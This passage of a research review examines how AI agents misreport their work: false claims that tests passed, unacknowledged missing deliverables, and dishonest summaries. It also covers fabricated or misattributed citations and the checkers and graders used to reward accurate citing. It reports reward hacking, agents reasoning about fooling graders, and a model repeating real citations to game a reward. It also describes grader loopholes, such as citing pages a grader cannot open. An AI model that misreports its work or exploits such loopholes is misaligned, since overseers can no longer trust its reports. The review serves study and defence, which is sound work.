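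It is not a reliable upper limit either, because the labelling model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, applied the Unverified Claim label about a tenth as often as people did. The researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on 182 failed runs, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.51 with the human labels overall. Two panels of human labellers reached 0.66 with each other across all categories, and at least 0.5 on both False Success Claim and Unverified Claim.

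The split between the two categories also depended on wording. When the researchers tightened the rule for False Success Claim, the model relabeled some of those runs as Unverified Claim.

Even a perfect labeller would understate how often agents skip checks, because the "Unverified Claim" label applies only when no more specific fault explains the failure. If an agent ran no tests and its code had an identifiable bug, the rules class the run as an "Algorithmic Bug".

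The Silent Deliverable rate, 1.4% to 7.3%, is closer to a rate of false reports of completed work. The labelling model was more reliable on this category, and the rules exclude agents that admitted the work was incomplete. But a missing file can be enough to trigger the label, whatever the agent wrote in its final message, so the category can include unacknowledged missing work even when the agent made no false statement.

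Some claims of success that were labeled false may also have been true. Human reviewers checking tasks for a smaller benchmark rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. On one question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the automatic judge rejected the mathematically correct answer in all 18 attempts. An agent that had properly checked that answer could still receive the label False Success Claim.

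### What do developers report about their own models?

Anthropic has published a figure that is closer to the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, covers the honesty of the model's summaries of coding work. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, gives the card's rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains.)

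That is a fourteenfold difference, but the percentages cover more than invented checks. A summary that hides a known fault or exaggerates what the code does can be dishonest even if every test it mentions ran. An evaluation may also concentrate on situations where a model is more likely to misreport, so the percentages may not apply to everyday use.

The same card describes failures in Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) covers 886 real sessions and identifies six recurring patterns. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped verification that would have taken almost no effort, and it presented guesses as facts. Effort is therefore unlikely to be the only reason agents skip checks. These patterns show that the behaviour occurs in real work, but not how common it is.

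Newer models are not necessarily more honest. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It was more likely to comply when a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) required it to assert something it knew to be false. In such cases the instruction is the immediate cause of the false statement, whatever role training played. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception by the model.

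OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. This matters especially for false reports of work, because an evaluator who reads only the final message will not detect a convincing false report.

### Is the reward responsible?

Text-only grading could explain false reports of checks, but so could at least two other causes. One is imitation. People who describe a finished change to a program often write that the tests pass, and seldom mention tests they skipped. A model trained on such descriptions could add the same claim out of habit.

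The other explanation is lost context. During a long task, a harness may shorten or drop older parts of the record to make room for new ones. If a summary keeps the plan "run all the tests" but omits whether the agent ran them, the agent may later report the plan as completed work. Qiu and colleagues suspected a related problem in PRBench, that agents drifted from early instructions.

Several comparisons could separate the three explanations. The table gives the result that each one predicts if it is the main cause.

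| Comparison | Reward | Imitation | Lost context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one model with credit for reporting tests and a copy without it | More false reports with the credit | Little difference | Little difference |
| Compare the model before and after reward training | A rise during reward training | False reports already common beforehand | Little change in runs of equal length |
| Compare short runs with long ones | False reports in both | False reports in both | False reports mainly in long runs |
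| Show the agent its full tool record as it writes the report | Little change | Little change | A sharp fall |
| Count real checks that the report leaves out | Few, if reporting them earns credit | Few, if people usually mention them | Many |

The last comparison is useful because an agent that has lost track of its work should sometimes fail to mention tests it ran. If it almost never does this but often reports running tests it did not run, lost context is an unlikely explanation.

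As with invented citations, the first comparison is the strongest test of reward. Researchers would have to count the false reports from the traces.

The causes can also combine. Imitation followed by reward may explain the claims of compliance in *OPD Before RL*, and an agent could learn to write "all tests pass" the same way.

### What the existing evidence supports

Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), who tested how often leading models exploit loopholes in their tasks, cites earlier work in which gameable rewards increased "tool-use deception" and sabotage of code. This supports the explanation that such rewards lead agents to report checks they did not run, but the rewards in that work may not have been text-only rubrics, and the deception may not have involved invented checks.

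In its 2024 research on reward tampering, Anthropic trained models in a series of environments that each offered a way to cheat. In the first, the model could echo a user's political views. In a later one, which closely resembles a process criterion, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. Anthropic created these opportunities to test whether minor cheating leads to more serious cheating, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training rewards a false report.

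The Harbor results show that training is not the only influence. GPT-5.4 left work missing without acknowledging it in 1.4% of failed runs in Codex and 4.9% in Terminus-2. The model was the same in both, so its training cannot explain the gap. Shi, Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to how strictly each harness enforces the rules for submitting work. They also observe that Terminus-2 moves an agent from planning to execution to completion, with no built-in step for checking and correcting the result. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only slightly more missing work in Terminus-2 than in their own companies' harnesses.

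Models' written reasoning provides another kind of evidence. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute focused on the risks of advanced AI, reports that agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader, some while referring to instructions not to cheat. Lost context cannot easily explain those cases, because the agent still has the instruction in view. However, the examples include agents that tamper with automated tests, which is different from reporting a test that was never run.

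MIRI also cites a finding by the researcher Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Thaman suggests that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A rationale alone therefore doesn't show that a model meant to deceive.

Reward could produce false reports in two ways. Training might strengthen the habit of writing that tests passed, or the model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which OpenAI calls "reward-seeking". OpenAI compares learning such an unintended proxy to an image classifier learning to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The classifier looks accurate until it receives X-rays from other hospitals.

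Researchers could test whether an agent invents checks to earn reward or out of habit by changing what it believes about its grader. They would give the agent the same tasks throughout, telling it in half the runs that the grader reads only the final message and in the other half that the grader also reads the tool trace. A reward-seeking agent should invent fewer checks when it expects the grader to read the trace, while an agent acting from habit should invent about as many either way, unless the mention of the trace also reminds it to run the tests.

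## How far does checking that a source exists help?

Looking up each reference catches most fabricated citations, but training a model to pass this check has had mixed results. In a model without search, the training cut the share of fabricated references only from 85.5% to 76.7%, and it did not reward the model for choosing relevant papers. Models that can search for sources have improved much more.

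Checking a citation's form does not show that the source exists. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal vocabulary and length. Every case name they extracted from its test answers passed a check for plausible form, so only a search of a case database could show which cases were real.

### How an existence check works

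Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that looks up references in scholarly databases. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project from 2026, adapted it for use as a training reward. Goyal's version has five steps:

1. A parser finds the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, journal, year and any DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).
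2. If there is a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and compares the registered title with the cited one.
3. If there is no DOI, or the lookup fails, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, by title and author.
4. It scores how closely each record it finds matches the reference.
5. It accepts the reference if the best match scores at least 70 and the titles are more than 70% similar.

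The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{2t+a}{3}+y+0.3\,j$$

where *t*, *a* and *j* are the similarities of the title, authors and journal, each from 0 to 100. The year bonus *y* is 40 for an exact match, 15 for a difference of one year and 5 for two. The table applies the formula to invented examples without a DOI. (The program caps scores at 100 for Crossref and 90 for OpenAlex, which does not affect these verdicts.)

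| Reference | *t* | *a* | *y* | *j* | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 170 | Accept |
| Year wrong by three | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 130 | Accept |
| Real title, different authors | 100 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 137 | Accept |
| Real authors, invented title | 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 130 | Reject, title too different |

The check tolerates a wrong year, which is sensible because a reader can still find the paper. But it also accepts a real title with entirely different authors. Abbonato's original penalizes this by subtracting half a point for each point that author similarity falls below 100, so the third reference would drop to 50 before further deductions for each name that matches no real author.

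Newer tools vary the same steps. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a language model to split the reference into fields, then compares each one with records in Semantic Scholar, another academic index. *CiteAudit* divides extraction, retrieval, matching and judgment among several agents. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) works offline and takes seconds on an ordinary laptop. Court cases need a different database, so *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) looks them up in CourtListener.

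### How often do the checks go wrong?

Goyal tested the adapted checker on 47 references already known to be real or fake. It accepted none of the fakes but rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, mainly conference papers, preprints and works with short titles.

The checker accepted no fake references, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the test contained few fakes. The checker accepted 35 of the 47 references, so at most 12 were fake. A checker that misses a fifth of all fakes would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time.

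In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. 71 of the references were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and works that could not be found.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
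| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

CheckIfExist, from which Goyal's checker is derived, missed only two problem references but flagged nearly half of the sound ones. Some of these false alarms came from misreading PDF files, a problem that a checker reading a model's text directly would avoid. Others came from incomplete records and gaps in the databases. Crossref can lack preprints, regional journals and older works, while HalluCiteChecker relies on three databases that cover little medicine. Failed lookups also cause false alarms, and in Naboulsi's study they pushed verdicts on real works towards "fabricated".

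A person checking a manuscript can investigate each false alarm, but a training reward applies it automatically.

### Training a model against the check

Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer medical questions with references from memory. The reward was

$$R=\frac{N_{\text{valid}}-2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N}-0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where *N* is the number of references, |*S*| is the number of sentences and *k* is how many of those sentences have no citation. A response with no references scored −1. Training used GRPO with four responses to each of 1,479 questions about COVID-19. Goyal then evaluated the model on 40 other medical questions, with four responses to each.

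| Training step | Fabricated references | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | −1.56 |
| 250 | 81.6% | −1.46 |
| 500 | 81.0% | −1.46 |
| 750 | 76.7% | −1.31 |
| 1,000 | 77.8% | −1.33 |
| 1,250 | 79.2% | −1.38 |
| 1,479 | 79.7% | −1.41 |

The last three rows come from a continuation that held the learning rate constant after step 750. The original run, in which the learning rate kept falling, had also slipped to 79.2% by step 1,000. The decline is small enough that it could be chance. Goyal suggests that the model may have drifted too far from its starting point and lost some of its memory of real papers, but did not test this.

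At step 750, rewards had improved on 30 of the 40 questions. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. However, Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, which probably makes the 76.7% figure too high. Goyal also ran the training with only one random seed.

A model's knowledge seems to have mattered more than the reward. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that wasn't trained with the reward fabricated 68.5% of its references, which was below the lowest rate reached by the trained 8-billion-parameter model.

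### Why didn't the model stop citing?

Ignoring the small last term, a response in which a share *v* of the references is real earns

$$v-2(1-v)=3v-2$$

Citing nothing scores −1, so citing is better only when *v* is above one third. At the start *v* was 0.145, which gives −1.56, so the model could have gained more than half a point by citing nothing. Citing nothing would still have scored higher at step 750, when *v* was 0.233. Yet the average number of references per response rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7.

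Other models have stopped answering under similar incentives. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of error penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, and proves that under certain conditions it makes a model drift towards refusing everything. In the paper's experiments, it took no more than ten training steps for models to stop answering questions they could still solve. One of the conditions is that answering every question earns less than abstaining. Similarly, in Goyal's project, citing earned less than not citing.

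The most likely explanation is that Goyal's model almost never left out references during training. Che and colleagues' scheme includes abstaining as an explicit option, whereas Goyal's model routinely ended its answers with a list of references. It had written 3,000 training responses by step 750. If one in 1,000 had no references, training could have reinforced leaving them out only about three times. Goyal does not report how often this happened.

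Small improvements were much easier to find. In a list of seven references, replacing one fake with a real paper raises the reward by 3/7, or about 0.43. Responses to the same question often differ by a reference or two, so GRPO could often reinforce the better lists. The training method also limited how far the model could move from its original behavior.

Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model that it may leave out references. If the model included them only because it had rarely tried leaving them out, it should soon start omitting them. Lowering the score for omitting references to −2 would remove the incentive to do so, because even a list of seven fake references would score −2. But it would also restore the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues describe.

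Under Goyal's reward, a real reference earns 1 − 3*f* on average, where *f* is the checker's false-alarm rate. This is 0.77 at the 7.7% rate Goyal measured. At the rate Badalova and Mayr found for CheckIfExist, it would be −0.44, so a model that cited only real works would have a negative average reward.

### Did the model game the check?

Goyal looked for six signs of gaming at step 750. The model did not reuse the same references across questions, repeat entries more often, crowd citations into single sentences or use citation numbers that matched no entry. The share of responses with the lowest rewards, in which every reference was fake, fell from 39% to 28%.

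The sixth test compared the number of references in responses that earned a positive reward. These averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 at step 750, which Goyal takes as evidence that the model was no longer scoring well by citing few sources. But only 1.9% of the 160 responses earned a positive reward before training and 2.5% after, or about three and four responses, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

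The audit also leaves out a drop in the share of references with a DOI, from 54% to 14%, which could account for part of the gain. The checker fails a reference if its DOI belongs to a different paper, even if the title is real. In one answer from before training, four of the six rejected references failed because of their DOIs. Without the DOIs, the checker would have searched for those titles and might have found some of them. The model could therefore have raised its score partly by leaving out bad DOIs while citing the same papers. Rescoring the original answers without their DOIs would show how much this contributed.

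A legal model did game a similar reward. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its statute citations that matched real laws, and the model learned to repeat citations of real statutes. An answer that cites one real statute and one invented one scores 0.5. Citing the real statute nine times raises the score to 0.9, even though the invented one is still there.

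| Measure | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for real statutes | 0.542 | 0.934 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 |
| Score for applying the right law | 0.667 | 0.669 |

The averages suggest that each response originally had about 1.5 invented citations. If the model had kept those and added only real ones until the total reached 12.46, the reward would have risen to about 0.88, so repetition could explain most of the increase. When Hu and colleagues switched the reward off once it stopped helping, the model gave 4.27 citations per response and its legal score rose to 0.681.

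Goyal's reward has the same loophole because it also depends on the share of references that are real. The model never learned to exploit it, possibly because people often mention a statute several times in an argument but rarely list the same paper twice in a bibliography. Counting each source once would close the loophole in both cases.

### Famous papers on the wrong topic

Rewarding a model for citing sources that exist also favours papers that are easy to remember. Suppose a model can correctly recall a little-known but relevant paper 20% of the time and a famous one on a neighbouring topic 80% of the time. Under Goyal's reward, citing the little-known paper earns −1.4 on average and citing the famous one earns 0.4.

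Goyal saw signs of this shift. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 responses. On some questions this was an improvement. In an answer about irritable bowel syndrome, the trained model cited a real review from that journal, and five of its nine references were real, up from two of eight before training.

The shift to better-known work made the answer worse on a niche question about how cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The original model had cited a study with a title on exactly that subject, while the trained model cited papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The trained model's reward fell more on this question than on any other. But if all those papers had passed the check, the answer would have earned full credit for references that did not address the question.

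### What changes when the model can search?

A model with a search tool can look up sources instead of recalling them, and the check can require it to cite only what it found. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fill in missing citations in scientific papers. The model could choose only from papers its searches had returned, so it could not cite a fabricated one. The reward was 1 for choosing the paper the original author had cited and 0 otherwise.

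Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8% with only 350 training examples. This reward discourages citing famous but irrelevant papers, although it gives no credit for citing a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these training runs, which used 72,000 examples to train 30-billion-parameter models to write peer reviews and authors' replies. Every reference had to match the title and identifier of a paper in the agent's search log, and a single failure took a point off the whole attempt's reward. Other parts of the reward penalised duplicate references, excessive citing and failure to search, which discouraged padding the references or citing nothing.

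The average score on this check rose from −0.817 to 0.856 for reviews. If each attempt scores either −1 or 1, as these averages suggest, the share with no unsupported entries rose from about 9% to 93%. The model learned the required format within 100 steps, but its reference score kept improving for most of the run. The low starting score overstates fabrication because the check also rejects real papers that the model remembered without searching.

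Models can also use an existence check while answering, without further training. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three commercial models a tool that tests web links. If a page is missing, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there is a copy, the page has probably gone offline. Otherwise, it may never have existed.

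After the models checked and corrected their own answers, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. In a sample of these unclassified links, 89% led to pages that were either working or blocked.

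The tool helped only if the model acted on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still broken.

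## What about real sources that do not support the claim?

Checking that a source exists cannot reveal whether it supports the claim, and in systems that search the web, real sources that do not support their claims are now far more common than dead links. In 2026 tests of leading commercial models, at least 94% of cited links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Graders that read the source catch many of these mismatches, but they miss subtle ones and reject many sound citations, which matters when their verdicts are used as a reward.

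### Why an existence check cannot catch it

A misattributed citation has the right title, authors and address, but the source does not support the sentence that cites it. Someone has to read both to find the error.

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, found that the briefs in a criminal appeal cited real authorities but that the quotations did not appear in them, as quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer. The lawyer's office had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

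Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) write in *Hallucination-Free?* that citing a real source that does not support the claim may be more dangerous than citing an invented case, because the error is harder to spot. A title search can expose an invented case, but to catch a misattributed one, a reader has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose separate measures for the two problems. "Provenance coverage" is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source. "Provenance soundness" is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim. If a report links each of its 20 claims to one real page, and eight of the pages support their claims, coverage is 100% and soundness is 40%. They argue for measuring both, but they take their failure rates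 for current agents from earlier studies.

### Six ways a real source can fail a claim

- The source is off the topic. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a ruling on the rights of criminal suspects. The famous papers on neighbouring topics in Goyal's project were a milder case.
- The source is on the topic but silent on the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes a filing that cited a real defamation ruling for the rule that a plaintiff must show the exact words and where they came from. The ruling does not discuss that question.
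- The source is weaker than the claim. In a test item from the same paper, the original sentence says that certain rules cannot support a claim of retaliatory dismissal. The altered sentence says that no private policy can do so under Kansas law.
- The source contradicts the claim. Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, described a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the very ruling that overturned it, as LLRX recounts.
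- The source came after the claim. A model writes what its training already suggests and then attaches something to cite. Rasheed and colleagues report that the chemistry agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.
- The source is one of many cited in bulk. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found that You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and never cited two-thirds of them in the text.

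Only a record of the model's searches and drafts, not the finished report, would show whether it found a source after writing the claim. Such a source might still support the claim, in which case the citation is accurate although the model did not rely on it.

Citing sources in bulk is an obvious response to a criterion that counts them, and Naboulsi's preference model, which mainly rewarded quantity, would have favoured it. It also makes claims harder to check. If only one of a claim's ten sources supports it, the claim is still supported, but a reader may have to open all ten to find that source.

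Search tools partly explain why so many sources that fail to support a claim are still on its topic. Many of these tools rank pages by how similar their subject is to the query. A paper showing that a treatment works and a paper showing that it fails are both good matches for the sentence "the treatment works". Rasheed and colleagues argue that larger models cannot fix this because similarity scores do not represent support or contradiction. Their conclusion goes too far, since a model can read the retrieved pages before it writes, and some models cite them much more accurately than others.

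### How often does it happen in research reports?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model worked as a deep research agent and wrote a report with links. A program paired each claim with its link and checked whether the page opened. A language model then judged separately whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table shows results for six of the models.

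| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links opened most often, but the pages it cited supported fewer than half of its claims. A reward that tested only whether links open would therefore rank it above Claude Opus 4.5.

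More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At least 92% of the links still worked and were on topic. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

The method may account for part of that fall. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a sentence that had nothing to do with the source can count as a failure. Some of the results also seem to come from few citations. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's scores of 98.0% and 61.2% at 50 tool calls are consistent with 48 and 30 citations out of 49.

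*DeepTRACE* uses older data, from August 2025, but it also counts claims that none of the listed sources support. Venkit and colleagues asked nine public search and research systems 303 questions. For each answer, they filled in two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In one they marked the sources each statement cited, and in the other the sources that a language model judged to support it.

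In the paper's example, four of the answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid contains ten matches, so the answer cited only 40% of the available support. The table gives the results for the deep research systems.

| System | Citations that support the statement | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | Listed sources never cited |
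|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 66.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 14.5% |

These figures need some caution. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten percentage points below the figure in its table. Perplexity's average answer had about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. This seems possible only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the grader had classed as irrelevant to the question.

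Both studies cover models that newer ones have since replaced. They agree that a working, relevant link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim, as SourceCheckup also found for medical answers.

### What do studies of legal research tools add?

Legal tools search a database of real cases, so testing them shows whether access to real sources is enough to prevent citation errors. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three commercial tools and reviewed the answers by hand. They call a correct answer "grounded" if its citations are valid, "misgrounded" if it cites a source that does not support it, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing for its key claims. Incorrect and misgrounded answers count as hallucinations. An ungrounded answer counts only as incomplete because it makes no false statement about a source.

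Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about one in three. GPT-4 without a database did worse than all three. The rates combine wrong answers with right answers that cite the wrong source, so they do not measure misattribution alone. But they show that a tool can mislead even when it links only to real cases. For example, when asked about a fictional judge's opinions, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

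Both publishers disputed the results and have since released newer products. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part in a later test by the evaluation company Vals AI, so that test does not settle the matter. LawSites' *Vals AI Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI tools in the test were more accurate than lawyers. A tool that is usually right can therefore still misattribute a citation, and its users have less reason to check.

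The wider problem of AI hallucinations continues in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 affected court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers only known cases and includes those with invented citations, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

### Does a citation grader have to be an expensive model?

Checking support requires a grader that reads the source. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested whether cheap models can do this well enough to supply a training reward. Several of them had also worked on *Cited but Not Verified*. They built the test in four steps:

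1. They generated a long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to black holes, with a source for each claim.
2. They altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, exaggerating a number or swapping in a link to an unrelated page.
3. Six language models judged each of the 624 claim–source pairs on relevance and on factual support, which gave 1,248 decisions.
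4. A human reviewer checked every decision and settled the 378 on which the models had disagreed.

A source can meet one of the two criteria and fail the other. One altered claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a calculus textbook cited as the source. The textbook covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it does not support the claim.

Leung and colleagues then compared eight graders' judgments with the final labels. The table shows each grader's F1 score and its cost relative to the cheapest grader. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a grader accepts most of the good citations and few of the bad ones.

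| Grader | Cost | Relevance F1 | Factual support F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

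Price did not predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini judged relevance most accurately, at about 4% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. On factual support, the margins of error of all eight graders overlap, so the results are not precise enough to rank them.

The graders' main fault was rejecting good citations. They caught about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the reversed claims. But GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest, rejected 47% of the citations that supported their claims, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. The two graders had similar F1 scores, which, combined with these rates, imply that GPT-OSS-120B accepted only about 2% of unsupported citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 14%.

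Grader errors also affect how to read the rates for research reports, which came from language-model graders too. If a model's true support rate was 90%, a grader with GPT-OSS-120B's error rates would report about 48%. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their grader, but their figures could still understate how often sources support the claims.

The benchmark is limited because it consists of one report and two of the eight graders helped produce the labels. Only 18.4% of the pairs passed on factual support, although about 40% of the claims were unaltered, so many of the original claims seem to have lacked support.

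### Why do graders misjudge real sources?

Graders often treat a source on the right topic as support. Verma (2026) tested this in *Is this Citation on Point?* with real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Some test items replaced the cited case with a different one. Others kept the case but changed the page number, so the grader received a different page that usually did not contain the point. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

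One opinion quoted a case for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". The substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5, which was supposed to check the citation, accepted the page and attributed to it a sentence that it did not contain. GPT-5 invented a similar justification for about two-thirds of the errors it missed.

Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and reject pages that were merely on the topic. The table shows the effect for court opinions.

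| Grader | Wrong pages caught | With stricter instructions | Sound citations rejected | With stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 77.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The instructions made every model catch more errors but also reject more sound citations. An ordinary text search could have flagged most of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed in items with a direct quotation, because the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of those cases.

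Long sources are also hard to check. Verma gave the models the cited page, but a grader with only a link has to find the relevant passage first. Onweller and colleagues cut each source to 5,000 characters for the relevance check. If the factual check had the same limit, it would have missed any support that came later in the document. An agent can search the whole text, but this takes time. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a GPT-5 agent took an average of 15 steps to check each short excerpt from a brief and reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts.

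Sometimes the grader cannot read the source. Venkit and colleagues left about 15% of web addresses out of their calculations because paywalls or missing pages kept their software from opening them. In a training reward, leaving these sources out would give a policy an incentive to cite pages that the grader cannot open. Counting them as failures would penalise honest citations of subscription journals. In the legal study, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the sound citations that were missing from a free case database, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

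Web pages also change. A news site may correct a figure after an agent has cited it, and a grader that opens the page a week later will find a mismatch that did not exist when the agent wrote the report.

### What do these error rates mean for training?

A policy in training responds to both kinds of error. The next table shows the average reward for one citation, as a share of the criterion's weight, based on the error rates from Leung and colleagues' benchmark. A claim without a citation earns 0.

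| Penalty for a rejected citation | GPT-OSS-120B, supported | GPT-OSS-120B, unsupported | GPT-5.4-mini, supported | GPT-5.4-mini, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Half the weight | 0.30 | −0.47 | 0.73 | −0.29 |
| Twice the weight | −0.41 | −1.93 | 0.45 | −1.58 |

Without a penalty, citing an irrelevant page always earns more on average than citing nothing. With a penalty of twice the weight, even a sound citation would lose reward on average under GPT-OSS-120B, and the policy could learn to stop citing. A penalty of half the weight avoids both problems at these error rates.

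But the error rates will probably change. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 99.2% of the wrong cases in Verma's court opinions and 36.5% of the wrong pages. Suppose a policy starts with 90 wrong cases for every 10 wrong pages. The grader would catch about 93% of these bad citations. If training then removed the wrong cases and left the wrong pages, the same grader would catch only 36.5%, and a wrong page would receive an average reward of 0.45 even with the half-weight penalty.

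GRPO's group comparison can amplify even rare mistakes by the grader. If each of 16 rollouts contains one unsupported citation and the grader accepts 14% of such citations, at least one will pass about 91% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. With a 2% acceptance rate, the chance is about 30%.

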